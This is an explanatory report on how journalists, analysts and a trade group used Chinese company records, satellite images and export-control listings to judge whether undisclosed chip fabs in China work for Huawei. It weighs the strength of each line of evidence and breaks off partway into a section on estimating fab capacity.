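# How open-source investigators mapped Huawei-linked and undisclosed chip fabs in China

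## Why chip fabs tied to Huawei were built under other companies' names

Huawei, based in Shenzhen in southern China, makes phones and telecoms equipment and designs its own processors, including chips for artificial intelligence. The United States has restricted sales to the company since 2019. In the following years, a number of chip factories were built in China under company names little known outside the industry. Journalists, market analysts, think tanks and an American trade group came to suspect that several of them were working for Huawei. These investigators could not inspect the factories, so they relied on company registers, satellite pictures, machinery sales figures, people willing to talk, and finished chips that laboratories cut open. Huawei denies operating a network of such factories.

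### What a fab does

A fab is a factory that builds electronic circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Machines lay down a film of material (deposition), print a pattern on it with light (lithography) and remove whatever the pattern leaves exposed (etching). An advanced chip goes through hundreds of these steps, with inspection machines checking the work in between. The industry calls this machinery wafer fabrication equipment. It needs a large, very steady supply of electricity, and it is kept in a cleanroom, a hall with heavily filtered air, because a speck of dust can ruin a circuit. A fab's capacity is usually measured in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers that enter processing.

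Machines alone do not yield many usable chips. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that about 80 of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chips fit on a 300 mm wafer. According to one of its sources, only about 16 of those, or 20 percent, fully worked. The Financial Times had reported a success rate of about 40 percent, which CSIS's industry sources disputed. Engineers raise the rate by running wafers, finding faults and adjusting, which takes experienced staff and a lot of production. A finished plant full of equipment may therefore still be far from supplying chips to customers.

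Manufacturers label each generation of their technology with a process node, such as 28 nm or 7 nm (nanometres, or billionths of a metre). A smaller number means finer features and more circuitry in the same area. The labels are imprecise, and companies choose them with the law in mind. When the United States changed the method of measurement in its rules in 2023, a process at the Chinese memory maker CXMT went from restricted to unrestricted. CXMT also renamed the process from 17 or 18.5 nm to 19 nm without changing it, according to *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (2024), an analysis by Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala for the research firm SemiAnalysis.

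Export controls are tightest on lithography machines. The newest kind uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Only the Dutch company ASML has built these machines in volume, and export controls have kept them out of China. The older kind uses deep ultraviolet light (DUV), and Chinese fabs reach 7 nm with it by exposing each wafer several times, according to heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*, a summary of a 2025 Financial Times investigation. Much of the other equipment is less specialized. Patel and colleagues stress that tools imported for an older process can also be used for an advanced one, so a fab's purchases alone don't show what it is for.

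### How Huawei lost its manufacturer

For years Huawei designed its chips and paid TSMC of Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker, to make them. In 2019 the US Commerce Department placed Huawei on its Entity List, a register of organisations that suppliers need a licence to deal with. In 2020 the department extended the restrictions to chips that foreign firms made with American technology, which cut Huawei off from TSMC. Huawei had planned to have TSMC make a 7 nm AI processor that year.

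That left Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) of Shanghai, China's most advanced contract chipmaker. SMIC has produced 7 nm chips since July 2021 and became the manufacturer of Huawei's phone and AI processors. But SMIC is also under American restrictions and has other customers, and Huawei alone wants 7 nm chips for phones, laptops, data centres and telecoms equipment. In July 2026, *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (Amir, 2026) described Huawei as still reliant on SMIC for its processors.

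A company in that position would want more capacity, preferably capacity it does not have to share. There is also evidence that Huawei has obtained chips through third parties. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC made more than two million Ascend dies (the individual pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) for shell companies acting on Huawei's behalf. In January 2025 the US government listed companies in the Sophgo group, a Chinese chip designer, partly because it saw a risk that they would divert goods to Huawei, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). But those cases concern buying chips. Running a fab through another company is a much larger undertaking, so the claim that Huawei does this needs separate evidence.

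### Rules that follow names and declared uses

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced export controls meant to keep China from making advanced chips, and it has revised them several times since. Some equipment now needs a licence for any Chinese buyer. For most other equipment, whether a licence is needed depends on who is buying it and what they will use it for.

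Under the end-use rule, a seller needs a licence for any item under American jurisdiction if the seller knows it will be used to make chips at a facility in China where advanced production takes place. The rule's reach depends heavily on what "knows" and "facility" mean. A seller with a plausible assurance from the customer may not know, and a facility can be one building on a larger site. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC fabs joined by a bridge, with an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between them. One building is on the Entity List and works on advanced chips. The other officially runs only older processes and can import tools that the first cannot.

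The Entity List restricts exports to named organisations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) describes how organisations are added and removed. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, can add an organisation by majority vote. It must have reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that the organisation is acting against American security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. Removing an organisation takes a unanimous vote. Anyone who wants to ship covered goods to a listed organisation must apply for a licence, and for most of the chip companies on the list the bureau applies a presumption of refusal. Each entry gives the organisation's name, any known aliases, and street addresses.

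An American manufacturer needs a licence to sell Huawei even an etching machine that is not under a country-wide restriction, and it will probably not get one. It can often ship the same machine without a licence to a newly formed company that declares it will make 28 nm chips. CSIS reports a similar pattern, citing anonymous sources. They said that SiEn, a chipmaker in Qingdao, and Pensun, one in Shenzhen, assured American suppliers that their tools would make only chips less advanced than 14 nm, and that both denied any affiliation with Huawei. According to the same sources, the two firms bought more equipment than they needed to serve their customers and later sold some of it to SMIC for its 7 nm plant. Such a transfer can require a new licence, but the machine is already in China by then, and the American authorities may never learn of the transfer.

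Patel and colleagues argue that shell companies can be set up faster than officials can list them. Their example is Pengjin, an unlisted start-up working with gallium nitride, a semiconductor material used in power electronics, which was building its cleanroom across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced chips. They want much stricter controls, and it is fair to read their argument with that in mind. Being so close gave the two fabs an opportunity to share tools, but it doesn't show that they did. They also point out that listed fabs could still buy some equipment. In late 2024 an etching chamber from Lam Research's factory in Malaysia could lawfully go to a listed Chinese fab, provided no American took part in making, selling, installing or servicing it. An unlisted fab could get equipment more easily, with American engineers to support it. That December the bureau narrowed the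 gap by extending its licence requirement to certain foreign-made goods bound for a designated set of companies, including PXW, SiEn and Pensun.

Another gap was that, historically, listing a firm did not restrict the companies it owned, as the law firm Fenwick explains in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule*. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed this with its Affiliates Rule, which covered any foreign company in which listed parties held 50 percent or more, alone or together, directly or through other firms. In November 2025 BIS suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade deal with China, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). A year later, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027, so for now the restrictions again apply only to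 companies named on the list.

The Affiliates Rule would not have covered every case anyway. If a city government's investment fund held the shares in a fab, Huawei could be its only customer, lend it engineers and choose its machines without owning any of it. The bureau would still have to find out about the arrangement and list the fab by name.

### The companies

The same firms appear across the investigations. The last column of the table below gives allegations, mainly from the bureau's listings, CSIS, Patel and colleagues, and heise online.

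| Company | City | Stated product | Alleged role |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC | Shanghai | Contract chipmaking | Huawei's main manufacturer, and buyer of other fabs' spare tools |
| PXW (Pengxinwei) | Shenzhen | Contract chipmaking | Advanced processor fab for Huawei |
| PXX (Pengxinxu), also PST or Pensun | Shenzhen | Chips less advanced than 14 nm | Huawei-linked fab that passed tools to SMIC |
| SwaySure | Shenzhen | Memory chips | Huawei's partner in memory |
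| SiEn | Qingdao | Chips less advanced than 14 nm | Huawei-linked fab that passed tools to SMIC |
| DGGMT | Dongguan | Chips, type unclear | Probably the plant CSIS calls Huawei's fab in Dongguan |
| Fujian Jinhua | Jinjiang | Memory chips | Alleged member of Huawei's network |
| Pengjin | Shenzhen | Gallium nitride chips | Possible importer of tools for PXW across the street |
| SiCarrier | Shenzhen | Chipmaking machines | Huawei's toolmaker under another name |

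The Bureau of Industry and Security lists PST, Pensun and PXX in its entry for a single company, Shenzhen Pengxinxu Technology, so anyone who treats Pensun and Pengxinxu as separate companies counts one firm twice.

### What the companies concealed

The existence of these plants was hardly a secret. The Financial Times located a Huawei plant in Guanlan, on the outskirts of Shenzhen, beside two others that it linked to SiCarrier and SwaySure. Satellites had a clear view of the complex from the start of construction in 2022, and the bureau publishes the street addresses of the companies it lists. But outsiders could not readily see what the plants made or who controlled them, and SiEn and Pensun gave their American suppliers assurances on both points.

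A plant like that is an undisclosed fab, meaning that anyone can see the building but its real controller, customer or product is not public. A hidden fab is one whose existence is secret. Attribution means establishing who controls a site and what it makes, which is different from finding the site. The investigators of Huawei's alleged network were nearly always doing attribution, often starting from a company name or an address. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how likely they would be to find a hidden fab, which by definition would be missing from the table above.

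It is also hard to establish who controls these companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security listed PXX, SwaySure, SiEn, SiCarrier and six other companies in December 2024 because they "pose a significant risk of contributing to the efforts of Huawei" to help China make advanced chips at home. That finding does not establish whether Huawei owns or directs any of them. In a separate summary, the bureau described fabs, toolmakers and investment firms among that month's additions as "acting at the behest of Beijing", which attributes control to the Chinese government rather than Huawei. Some details in the entries do suggest closer ties. The aliases for SiCarrier include "Huawei Starlight Engineering Department", and PXX and SwaySure share three floors of one Shenzhen office building. Amir takes the listings to imply that American officials regard the companies as one network, and calls this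 the nearest thing to official confirmation, but the bureau's stated reasons do not describe them that way.

Huawei denies the claim that it has effective control of at least 11 fabs, as Amir describes it. The largest version of the claim dates from July 2026. Li (2026), in *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence*, reported that Huawei was joining SwaySure and the Chinese government to build a plant in Shenzhen for DRAM, the working memory of computers. Days later, Mellor (2026), in *Huawei could become a DRAM fabber*, used press reports and analysts' posts to argue that Huawei was building memory fabs of its own. Earlier, in August 2023, when Bloomberg reported a trade group's warning about such fabs, TechNode noted that Huawei had not responded.

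At least some of the evidence may have an innocent explanation. Chipmakers commonly work with the firms that build their machines, and heise online reports that close links between formally separate companies are common in China, especially where city and state subsidies run to billions, but that the scale of cooperation in Guanlan is unusual. Huawei and the fabs could have shared backers and neighbouring plots because Huawei runs the fabs, or because Shenzhen is funding a local chip industry with Huawei as its biggest customer. Determining which is true requires evidence of who holds the shares, who appoints the managers and where the chips go.

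## Company records and the question of who controls the fabs

Finding out who holds the shares in a Chinese fab is usually the easy part, because companies in China have to register with the authorities. A registration gives the company's official Chinese name, address, capital, legal representative (the person who can sign for it) and, in most cases, shareholders. Commercial sites such as Tianyancha copy these records into searchable databases. An investigator looks up the fab's shareholders, then the shareholders of those shareholders, and continues until they reach a person or a government office.

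Investigators then look for links between the fab and other companies. They check whether a director of the fab also sits on a supplier's board, where the managers worked before, and whether two companies share an address or one has transferred patents to the other. Records often answer these questions precisely, but a shared address or a former Huawei manager may have an innocent explanation. Investigators therefore collect many such links around one company and infer control from the pattern. The inference is weaker if the same links also appear around fabs unconnected to Huawei, and the published investigations mostly don't make that comparison.

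### PXW, link by link

The ownership of PXW, the Shenzhen company that allegedly makes advanced processors for Huawei, can be traced through its parent group's annual reports. Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group's *2021年度报告*, the annual report of a city-owned holding company, gives June 2021 as PXW's registration date and Shenchao Technology as its only shareholder. The group owns all of Shenchao. Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group's *2022年度报告* (2023) names the group's own sole shareholder, the Shenzhen government's commission for state-owned assets. Every link in this chain is documented, and none includes Huawei. The Chinese characters for Huawei appear in both reports only as the given name of a deputy general manager, Lu Huawei, so keyword searches of such documents can mislead.

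PXW's ownership of the fab and the fab's planned size were public at this stage. The company's registered name includes the words "integrated circuit manufacturing". According to the 2021 report, it would make chips under contract for car electronics, connected devices and mobile devices, and aimed to reach a capacity of more than 20,000 wafers (presumably per month) by 2025. Its intended customers were identified only by market.

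The first link to Huawei is PXW's legal representative, Zhou Jin, whom Asia Times (2022) described as a former Huawei executive. A Chinese article a few months earlier had described Zhou as PXW's chief executive and the former finance chief of Huawei Marine Networks, a submarine-cable company in which Huawei held 51 percent until 2019. A company registry would normally list Zhou's post at PXW, but the career history rests on press reports. Even if both are right, they show that Zhou worked for Huawei, not that Zhou takes instructions from it. A city company hiring a senior manager in Huawei's home town would find many candidates who had worked at Huawei.

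The claim that PXW would supply Huawei came from the press. In October 2022, about 16 months after PXW's registration, Bloomberg reported that the company's purpose was to help Huawei get round American sanctions. Other reports at the time said PXW would take delivery of its machines in 2023 and start 28 nm production in 2025. Huawei declined to comment. That December, the US Commerce Department put PXW on the Entity List, citing information that it might divert goods to a company already listed. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2024), a congressional committee on the Chinese Communist Party, later quoted a sentence from that listing in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, but the quoted sentence does not name Huawei.

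Investigators can use the documents to trace PXW to the Shenzhen government. A former executive and unnamed sources connect PXW to Huawei, but the claim that Huawei directs the company is an inference.

The investment group's accounts also leave it unclear whether the city controlled the fabs. A parent company normally includes the assets of the subsidiaries it controls on its own balance sheet, where a large fab being built would appear as billions of yuan of construction in progress. Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group left that line blank for both 2021 and 2022. Its "other equity instrument investments", a category companies generally use for shareholdings without control, grew from 6.0 billion to 23.1 billion yuan in 2022. The group may have been investing in fabs that it did not consider itself to control. But the shares in PXW may also have moved to another city company by then,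 or PXW may have had little on its books, and the 23.1 billion yuan includes other investments.

The group had only 62 employees at the end of 2022, too few to run a chip factory, so somebody else must supply the expertise. PXW could have hired its own engineers, or Huawei could have lent them. The group's executives list their outside posts in the 2022 report, including board seats at SMIC's Shenzhen subsidiary, a leasing company and a silicon carbide maker, but none lists a post at PXW, SwaySure or PXX. The same report mentions that the group carried out a special study of "控股不控权", or holding a majority of the shares without the power. It doesn't name the companies concerned, and this is a common worry among Chinese state-asset officials, so the study is not evidence about PXW in particular. It does show that the group, which owns these fabs, did not assume that holding shares guaranteed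 control.

Company records also link SwaySure, the memory company, to the Shenzhen government. It registered in March 2022 with 5 billion yuan of capital, all of it under Shenzhen state control, according to an EqualOcean report based on Chinese state media. The House committee described SwaySure as run by former Huawei executives, but its best-known early hire, Yukio Sakamoto, had been president of the Japanese memory maker Elpida.

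### The trade group's five plants

In August 2023 the suspicion about PXW grew into a claim about a network, when Bloomberg reported a warning from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the chip industry's trade group in Washington. According to the SIA, Huawei had moved into chip production in 2022, had acquired at least two existing plants and was building three others. The SIA was concerned that Huawei might be using other companies' names. A Reuters story in Business Recorder put the estimated state funding at $30 billion, and according to DCD the money came from Beijing and Shenzhen. DCD also cited an SIA presentation, seen by Bloomberg, which estimated that at least 23 fabs were in the works across China, at a planned cost of more than $100 billion by 2030.

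The coverage reports the SIA's conclusions without its evidence, and does not explain how the association arrived at $30 billion or what it counted as an acquisition. The SIA did not immediately answer Reuters' questions. eeNews Europe's *Huawei reportedly building secret fab network* named PXW, PXX and SwaySure as fabs in the network and said the Shenzhen authorities were thought to own all or most of each. If so, Huawei could be building these three fabs without being their main owner.

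The SIA's members, which include Samsung, TSMC, Intel and ASML according to Mobile World Live, knew the market well and had a stake in the outcome. Companies like these sell machines to Chinese fabs or compete with them, so some of them probably knew more about the buyers than any journalist did. Their interests differed, since a chipmaker gains if Washington stops a subsidised rival from buying equipment, while a toolmaker loses a customer. Fox Business' *Huawei building secret chip network to dodge US sanctions* noted that chipmakers had also complained about export curbs going too far. The industry may have warned about companies buying under false names because it preferred enforcement against particular firms to a ban on whole categories of sales, but that is a guess about motive and doesn't make the warning wrong.

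The funding figure can be roughly checked against the investment group's accounts. Hmaidi (2024), in *Huawei is Quietly Dominating China's Semiconductor Supply Chain*, gives it as 215 billion yuan (about $30 billion) since 2021. The investment group, the known owner of the fabs, had total assets of 38.9 billion yuan at the end of 2022, which also had to cover all its other investments. The rest would have to come from Beijing, banks, other city companies or later years, which is possible. The figure also changed as people repeated it. The first reports of the SIA's estimate gave no clear period, Hmaidi counted it from 2021, and Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote in October 2024 that Huawei had received $30 billion "last year".

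### From five plants to eleven

Bloomberg's next report, *China Secretly Transforms Huawei Into Most Powerful Chip War Weapon* (December 2023), relied much more on records. Reporters used Tianyancha to list the holdings of Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group and found about a dozen companies in the chip supply chain, including three fabs that they described as linked to Huawei. They also found that one of the holdings, the toolmaker SiCarrier, was the largest shareholder in Zetop, which makes optical equipment, and that a state optics institute in Changchun was the second largest. In the published records of China's patent office, they found about a dozen patents that Huawei had transferred to SiCarrier.

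The statement that ties the whole portfolio to Huawei came from unnamed sources, who told Bloomberg that the city created the group in 2019 with orders to support China's chip efforts, and Huawei specifically. Summarising this account, the market research firm TrendForce (2023) described the group as a fund that China set up swiftly after Washington blacklisted Huawei on 15 May 2019. The group does date its founding to May 2019, but a city holding company probably takes longer than two weeks to plan, and the group attributes its founding to Shenzhen's development plans and a round of state-enterprise reform.

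In April 2024 Hmaidi, an analyst at the Berlin think tank MERICS, wrote more cautiously that Huawei was "building or supporting the construction of" five fabs and that outsiders did not know who played which role. That October the House committee named PXW, PXX, SwaySure and SiEn as members of a clandestine Huawei network. Twelve days later Patel and colleagues published a family tree of companies that they said Huawei controlled, from materials and optics to memory and processors. They called the tree incomplete. Their text does not give the evidence for each branch, so readers can't tell which links are based on shareholdings and which on what industry contacts said.

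These works rely on each other, so they are not independent findings. Patel and colleagues cite Nikkei Asia, Bloomberg and the House letter as earlier reports of the network. The letter cites Bloomberg and MERICS. On the fabs, Hmaidi cites Bloomberg's December investigation and two news stories about the SIA's warning, which Bloomberg had reported first. The committee's other sources included some weak ones. It cited a Baidu forum thread and a page from Baidu's question-and-answer site for the ties between SwaySure and Huawei, and a post on CSDN, a blogging site for programmers, for the three Shenzhen fabs' place in the city's plans.

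The largest count came from The Elec, a South Korean trade publication, in 2025. According to Tsai and Li's *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition*, The Elec counted seven chip companies that Huawei directly or indirectly controls, with 11 fabs between them, or about 20 sites including research centres. The seven are SiEn, DGGMT, PXW, PXX (under its newer name, PST), SwaySure, Pengjin and Fujian Jinhua. According to the same count, Qingdao's state-assets office oversees SiEn, Dongguan's oversees DGGMT, and Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group owns all of the four Shenzhen companies. If Huawei had acquired SiEn in the ordinary sense, one would expect Huawei to be listed instead of Qingdao.

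Tsai and Li's counts are inconsistent. They attribute five production fabs to SiEn, two to PXW and two to PST, then report three for SwaySure based on The Elec's reading of satellite pictures. That makes 12, more than their total of 11, even before counting DGGMT, Pengjin and Jinhua. They also give a total of 20 sites, but their ten research sites and 11 fabs add up to 21. The sources probably counted different things, such as buildings, production lines and plants still under construction. The claim that at least five of the 11 fabs can make chips below 7 nm also looks doubtful, since one of the five belongs to SwaySure, which makes memory, and even SMIC was making Huawei's processors at only about 7 nm.

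The Elec relied on people in the industry for the central claim, that Huawei runs all seven. One of them told Korean media that "all of these companies are recognized as being under Huawei", and that factory employees talked of Huawei operating them. This is some evidence, because engineers who move between these plants would notice who gives the orders, but people in an industry can also come to believe such a claim from reading the same articles. The sources also thought that the plant in Guanlan that the Financial Times had identified as Huawei's was probably SwaySure's.

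Summaries of earlier reporting can also misstate ownership. Tsai and Li write that Bloomberg found both Huawei and the Shenzhen group to be investors in the three fabs, but Bloomberg's text names only the group as an investor. Electronics360, summarising a Nikkei report, lists SiCarrier among Huawei's investments, but the investment group wrote in its 2021 report that it had set up SiCarrier itself. A list of Huawei's holdings compiled from such summaries would include shareholdings that the registry doesn't show.

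### What "control" would have to mean

The House committee's reasoning about SwaySure and PXX shows how heavily such arguments rely on shared ownership. Washington had listed PXW as a diversion risk. The same Shenzhen group controls SwaySure and, the committee believed, PXX. The members wrote that it therefore "stands to reason" that both companies carry the same risk, given their reported ties to Huawei.

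But the group has also made chip investments that neither the committee nor The Elec named as Huawei's. In 2021 it bought all of Founder Microelectronics, a Shenzhen chipmaker, and put 1.4 billion yuan into SMIC's Shenzhen subsidiary for a line making chips at 28 nm and older nodes. It held shares in the national chip investment fund, and in 2022 it was backing a large plant for China Resources Microelectronics. The common owner mainly shows that Shenzhen is funding a chip industry, and is far from enough to show that Huawei controls the fabs. Together with reported ties to Huawei, it may still be reason enough for an export official to refuse a sale, because the official has to decide only whether the sale is risky.

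Huawei does not usually need a city to hold shares on its behalf. It has its own investment arm, Hubble, which had stakes in at least 79 firms by mid-2023, according to a Korean report that Tsai and Li cite. Hubble appears openly as a shareholder. It is not listed as a shareholder in the fabs, but the registry cannot show whether this is because Huawei has no stake in them or because it stayed off the register to avoid alerting American suppliers.

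In its coverage of PXW, Asia Times recalled two earlier Huawei sales that also allow both readings. Huawei sold its phone brand Honor in November 2020 so that Honor could buy American chips, and a company owned by the Shenzhen government took control. The sale might have been a genuine one made under pressure or a way to park the business with a friendly owner. The records show more about Huawei Marine. Huawei sold its majority stake to the cable maker Hengtong in 2019 and became Hengtong's third-largest shareholder through the deal. The United States still listed Huawei Marine in August 2020. No comparable exchange of shares has come to light at the fabs.

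A looser meaning of control fits the evidence better. A fab that depended on Huawei for engineers, chip designs and most of its orders would find it hard to refuse Huawei's demands. Huawei does lend some companies its expertise. Nikkei's *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess* described a team of its engineers arriving in Jiangyin to turn SJ Semiconductor, a little-known supplier, into a serious chip-packaging company. Empyrean, which makes chip-design software, had received no Huawei investment but was "closely cooperating" with it on development and testing, according to a source in KrASIA's *Huawei's web of chipmaking firms scales up independent supply chains*. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Kharon that Huawei can fund start-ups and serve as their main customer, and that affiliation with it is a significant advantage for a Chinese chip company. This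 advantage gives small companies a reason to exaggerate their ties to Huawei when they do business in China, regardless of what they tell American suppliers.

A company that works closely with Huawei can also end the cooperation, which a company under Huawei's control could not do. Patel and colleagues counted CXMT, China's leading memory maker, as affiliated with Huawei. Digital Citizen's *CXMT Reportedly Removed Huawei-Linked Engineers From Its R&D Facility* reports that in June 2026, during a dispute over memory prices, CXMT told SiCarrier engineers working in the cleanrooms of its main research centre to remove their tools and leave. If the report is right, CXMT was a partner with its own bargaining power. PXW or SwaySure might have less, because they are younger and have fewer customers, but their shareholder records would not show this.

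Huawei rejects the whole account. It told Bloomberg in 2023 that the government was not helping it to develop chip technology and that the claim was "entirely speculation and conjecture based on information online". It also said that any suggestion of an in-depth partnership with SiCarrier on chip technologies was "inconsistent with the facts". The patents that Huawei transferred to SiCarrier show that the companies had dealings, but they don't directly contradict this denial, since the ones Bloomberg described concern soundproofing and data-centre design. The investment group's 2021 report contains a diagram of a planned local supply chain for power chips made from newer materials such as silicon carbide. It lists HiSilicon, Huawei's design subsidiary, among the chip designers and SiCarrier as the equipment maker. The city's holding company therefore saw the two as parts of one project,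 though a different one from PXW. The American listing of SiCarrier also includes the alias "Huawei Starlight Engineering Department". Together, this evidence makes Huawei's denial of a partnership with SiCarrier hard to believe.

The denial is harder to dismiss for the fabs. For PXW, the company records contain nothing comparable to the SiCarrier alias. Reports of a joint SwaySure-Huawei memory plant in 2026 remain unconfirmed, according to it-daily's *China's Memory Manufacturing Push*. Most likely, Shenzhen owns these fabs and built them with Huawei's needs in mind. Supply contracts or board minutes would show whether Huawei's managers can give orders there, but nobody has published any.

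### Foreign investigators lose access to records

Tracing Chinese companies became harder for foreigners in 2023. Chinese data providers cut off some overseas subscribers' access to company ownership details. In March the authorities closed the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that vets companies for clients, and detained five of its local staff. In April police questioned employees of the consultancy Bain in Shanghai, and in May security officers raided Capvision, which connects clients with industry experts. A broader anti-espionage law took effect in July. It covers documents and data related to national security but doesn't define them closely, so researchers in China can't easily judge the risk of looking up a chip company for a foreign client. Hmaidi wrote in 2024 that the law was hampering foreign companies' market research and background checks.

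Bloomberg was still citing registry records from Tianyancha that December, but its reporters combined them with sources that do not depend on a Chinese database company. These included the patent office's notices and LinkedIn, where they found five former ASML employees who said they had joined Huawei in 2021 or 2022. The Elec relied on insiders and satellite pictures. These alternatives also have gaps. LinkedIn shows only the job moves that people choose to post, and a patent notice appears only if the parties register the transfer under their real names.

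Annual reports of state-owned companies are another source. The investment group's are on a Shenzhen government website, but they also became less useful. Its 2022 report, dated June 2023, came out six months after Washington added PXW to the Entity List. The report names the SMIC, Founder, China Resources and silicon-carbide projects, but not SiCarrier or PXW, which had half a page to itself a year earlier. The group gives no reason for the omissions. It may have transferred its shares, or it may have decided that publicity was causing its companies to lose suppliers. Hmaidi thinks the Entity List generally discourages publicity, because a Chinese chip company that advertises its progress risks being listed.

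## Satellite images of the fab sites

Satellite companies can photograph Chinese factories without relying on Chinese registries, so foreign investigators still had this source in 2023 while they were losing access to shareholder records. Satellite images show a fab's location, its size and roughly when it was under construction. Registry entries contain very little about the plant, but they do list its owner on paper, which the images can't show.

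The best-known investigation based on satellite images is the Financial Times article "Satellite images reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China", published in early May 2025.

### Three plants in Guanlan

The newspaper reported that Huawei was leading the development of three chip plants in Guanlan, near its Shenzhen headquarters. Huawei would run one and make 7 nm phone processors and Ascend AI chips there. SiCarrier and SwaySure would run the other two.

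The reporters compared satellite images from 2022 and April 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Building an 'AI Supply Chain' in Shenzhen with Equipment, Design, and Production*. The images came from Planet Labs, a Californian company that operates imaging satellites. The reporters also inspected the sites in person and relied on unnamed sources close to the manufacturers, heise online reports.

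The satellite images support the reports of construction well. Work began in 2022, and by 2025 a very large complex stood there. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Builds 7nm AI Chip Line* (2025) reports that the factories had a distinctive design and took shape quickly. Their common style suggests that one client or one engineering firm planned all the buildings. The client could have been Huawei or the city, which was funding several chip companies at once and might well have reused one design.

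Satellite images cannot show a fab's process node, its product or who operates it, so the reporters had to rely on human sources for information about the production line. The headline therefore gave too much credit to the images, which revealed only a group of buildings.

Summaries of the investigation differ on whether the line was running. Heise online wrote that Huawei had reportedly put its plant into operation. TrendForce wrote that construction was nearing completion but full operation was at least a year away, because Huawei planned to rely heavily on untested Chinese machines. Asia Business Daily described the plants as still in a testing phase. Trial production would roughly fit all these accounts, but two satellite images taken three years apart can't show when a plant starts up.

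The images also seem to have shaped how people remember the story. In 2026 the technology site TechRadar dated the first link between Huawei and SwaySure to the Financial Times images, although the press had already linked the two companies in 2023, after the American trade group's warning.

### Huawei's plant or SwaySure's?

The Elec, the South Korean publication that counted 11 Huawei-controlled fabs, disputed part of the Guanlan story later in 2025. According to Tsai and Li, its sources thought the plant that the Financial Times had attributed to Huawei was probably SwaySure's. The Elec had also studied satellite images. It attributed three fabs to SwaySure, one of which reportedly used only Chinese tools from SiCarrier.

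The Financial Times and The Elec may have been describing the same building. The Financial Times expected Huawei's plant to depend heavily on untested Chinese machines, and The Elec described a SwaySure fab that had only Chinese machines. The Financial Times also described a complex of three plants in Guanlan, and The Elec counted three SwaySure fabs. But Tsai and Li don't give the locations of the SwaySure fabs, so the match is a guess.

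SwaySure is a memory company, so if the plant is SwaySure's, it probably makes memory, and China has one fewer source of advanced processors than the Financial Times report implied. The Elec's sources believed that Huawei directs SwaySure anyway. Both publications could therefore be right that Huawei controls the plant, but one of them would still be wrong about what it makes.

Sharper satellite images would not show what a fab makes or who controls it. From above, memory and processor fabs are both large halls with air-handling equipment, gas tanks and an electrical substation. A visitor might find a company name at the gate, but it would be the registered occupant's, and the suspicion about these fabs is that the registered occupant answers to somebody else. An employee could say what the fab makes and who controls it. A list of the machines inside could also show whether it makes memory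 or processors, because the two need different mixes of equipment.

Investigators similarly disagree about what PXW makes. According to TrendForce, the Financial Times drew on US Commerce Department information to describe PXW as a maker of older kinds of processor. Patel and colleagues call it a producer of advanced ones. The same image of PXW's fab could be consistent with both accounts.

### Bridges and neighbours

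Patel and colleagues used satellite images to argue that fabs free to import equipment were sharing it with fabs under American restrictions. Their best example is a pair of SMIC buildings joined by a bridge with a wafer track. Only one of the buildings is on the Entity List. A wafer could go through some steps in the restricted building and the others next door, without SMIC having to move any machines. They conclude that the two buildings have one continuous cleanroom and are effectively one fab.

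A satellite can photograph the bridge but not the track, so that detail must come from another source, which they don't name. They also don't document that wafers for advanced chips cross the bridge, but ask whether readers really believe that none do. The question is fair, since a company would hardly pay for a wafer track between two buildings unless it expected to use it. Some of the traffic could be innocent, for example if both buildings also process wafers for older chips.

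The US government adopted much the same reasoning five weeks later. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2024), suppliers should treat it as a warning sign if a customer's fab has "a bridge, tunnel, or other connection" to a building that makes advanced chips. They no longer need evidence that wafers move between the buildings. American officials regard the two as a single facility unless the Bureau of Industry and Security has confirmed in writing that the process next door is not advanced.

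That part of the rule applies only where there is a physical connection, so it does not cover the other two pairs that Patel and colleagues identified on satellite images: Pengjin and PXW, on opposite sides of a street, and a new Pensun fab beside SMIC. When they published in October 2024, only one company in each pair was on the Entity List, though the US government added Pensun that December.

The fact that two chip companies are neighbours is weak evidence that they share machines. Fabs need a lot of power, very pure water and special gases, so cities tend to put them in the same districts. In Shenzhen, the same city group also owns several of them, at least on paper. Many of these companies would probably be side by side even if they shared no machines.

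Fabs also don't need to be close together to pass on machines. SiEn, which sold tools to SMIC according to CSIS's sources, is in Qingdao, hundreds of kilometres from any SMIC fab in Shanghai or Shenzhen. Patel and colleagues themselves note that a supplier can deliver a tool to a warehouse and the buyer can later move it into any fab. An investigator who looked only for neighbouring fabs would miss cases like SiEn's and find many pairs that share nothing.

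Distance matters more if the fabs share wafers, because every trip takes time and risks contamination. Even then, the bridge is more important than distance, because without one, workers would have to pack the wafers into sealed boxes and drive them over, even to a fab across the street.

Of the two pairs of neighbours, Pensun and SMIC are the more suspicious. CSIS's sources separately said that Pensun sold tools to SMIC, which fits the picture, but no comparable testimony about Pengjin and PXW has come out. Pengjin's orders would be the best test of that pair. A maker of gallium nitride power chips has no obvious use for the equipment behind 7 nm processors, and the December rule in the Federal Register lists as a warning sign an order for advanced equipment from a fab that would not need it at its own level of technology.

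### From a roof to a number of wafers

Even if pictures can't settle who runs a fab, one might hope to estimate how much it can make. The usual method is to measure the building, work out how much of it is cleanroom, and multiply by the number of wafers that a square metre of cleanroom can start each month:

capacity = footprint × cleanroom share × cleanroom floors × wafer starts per square metre

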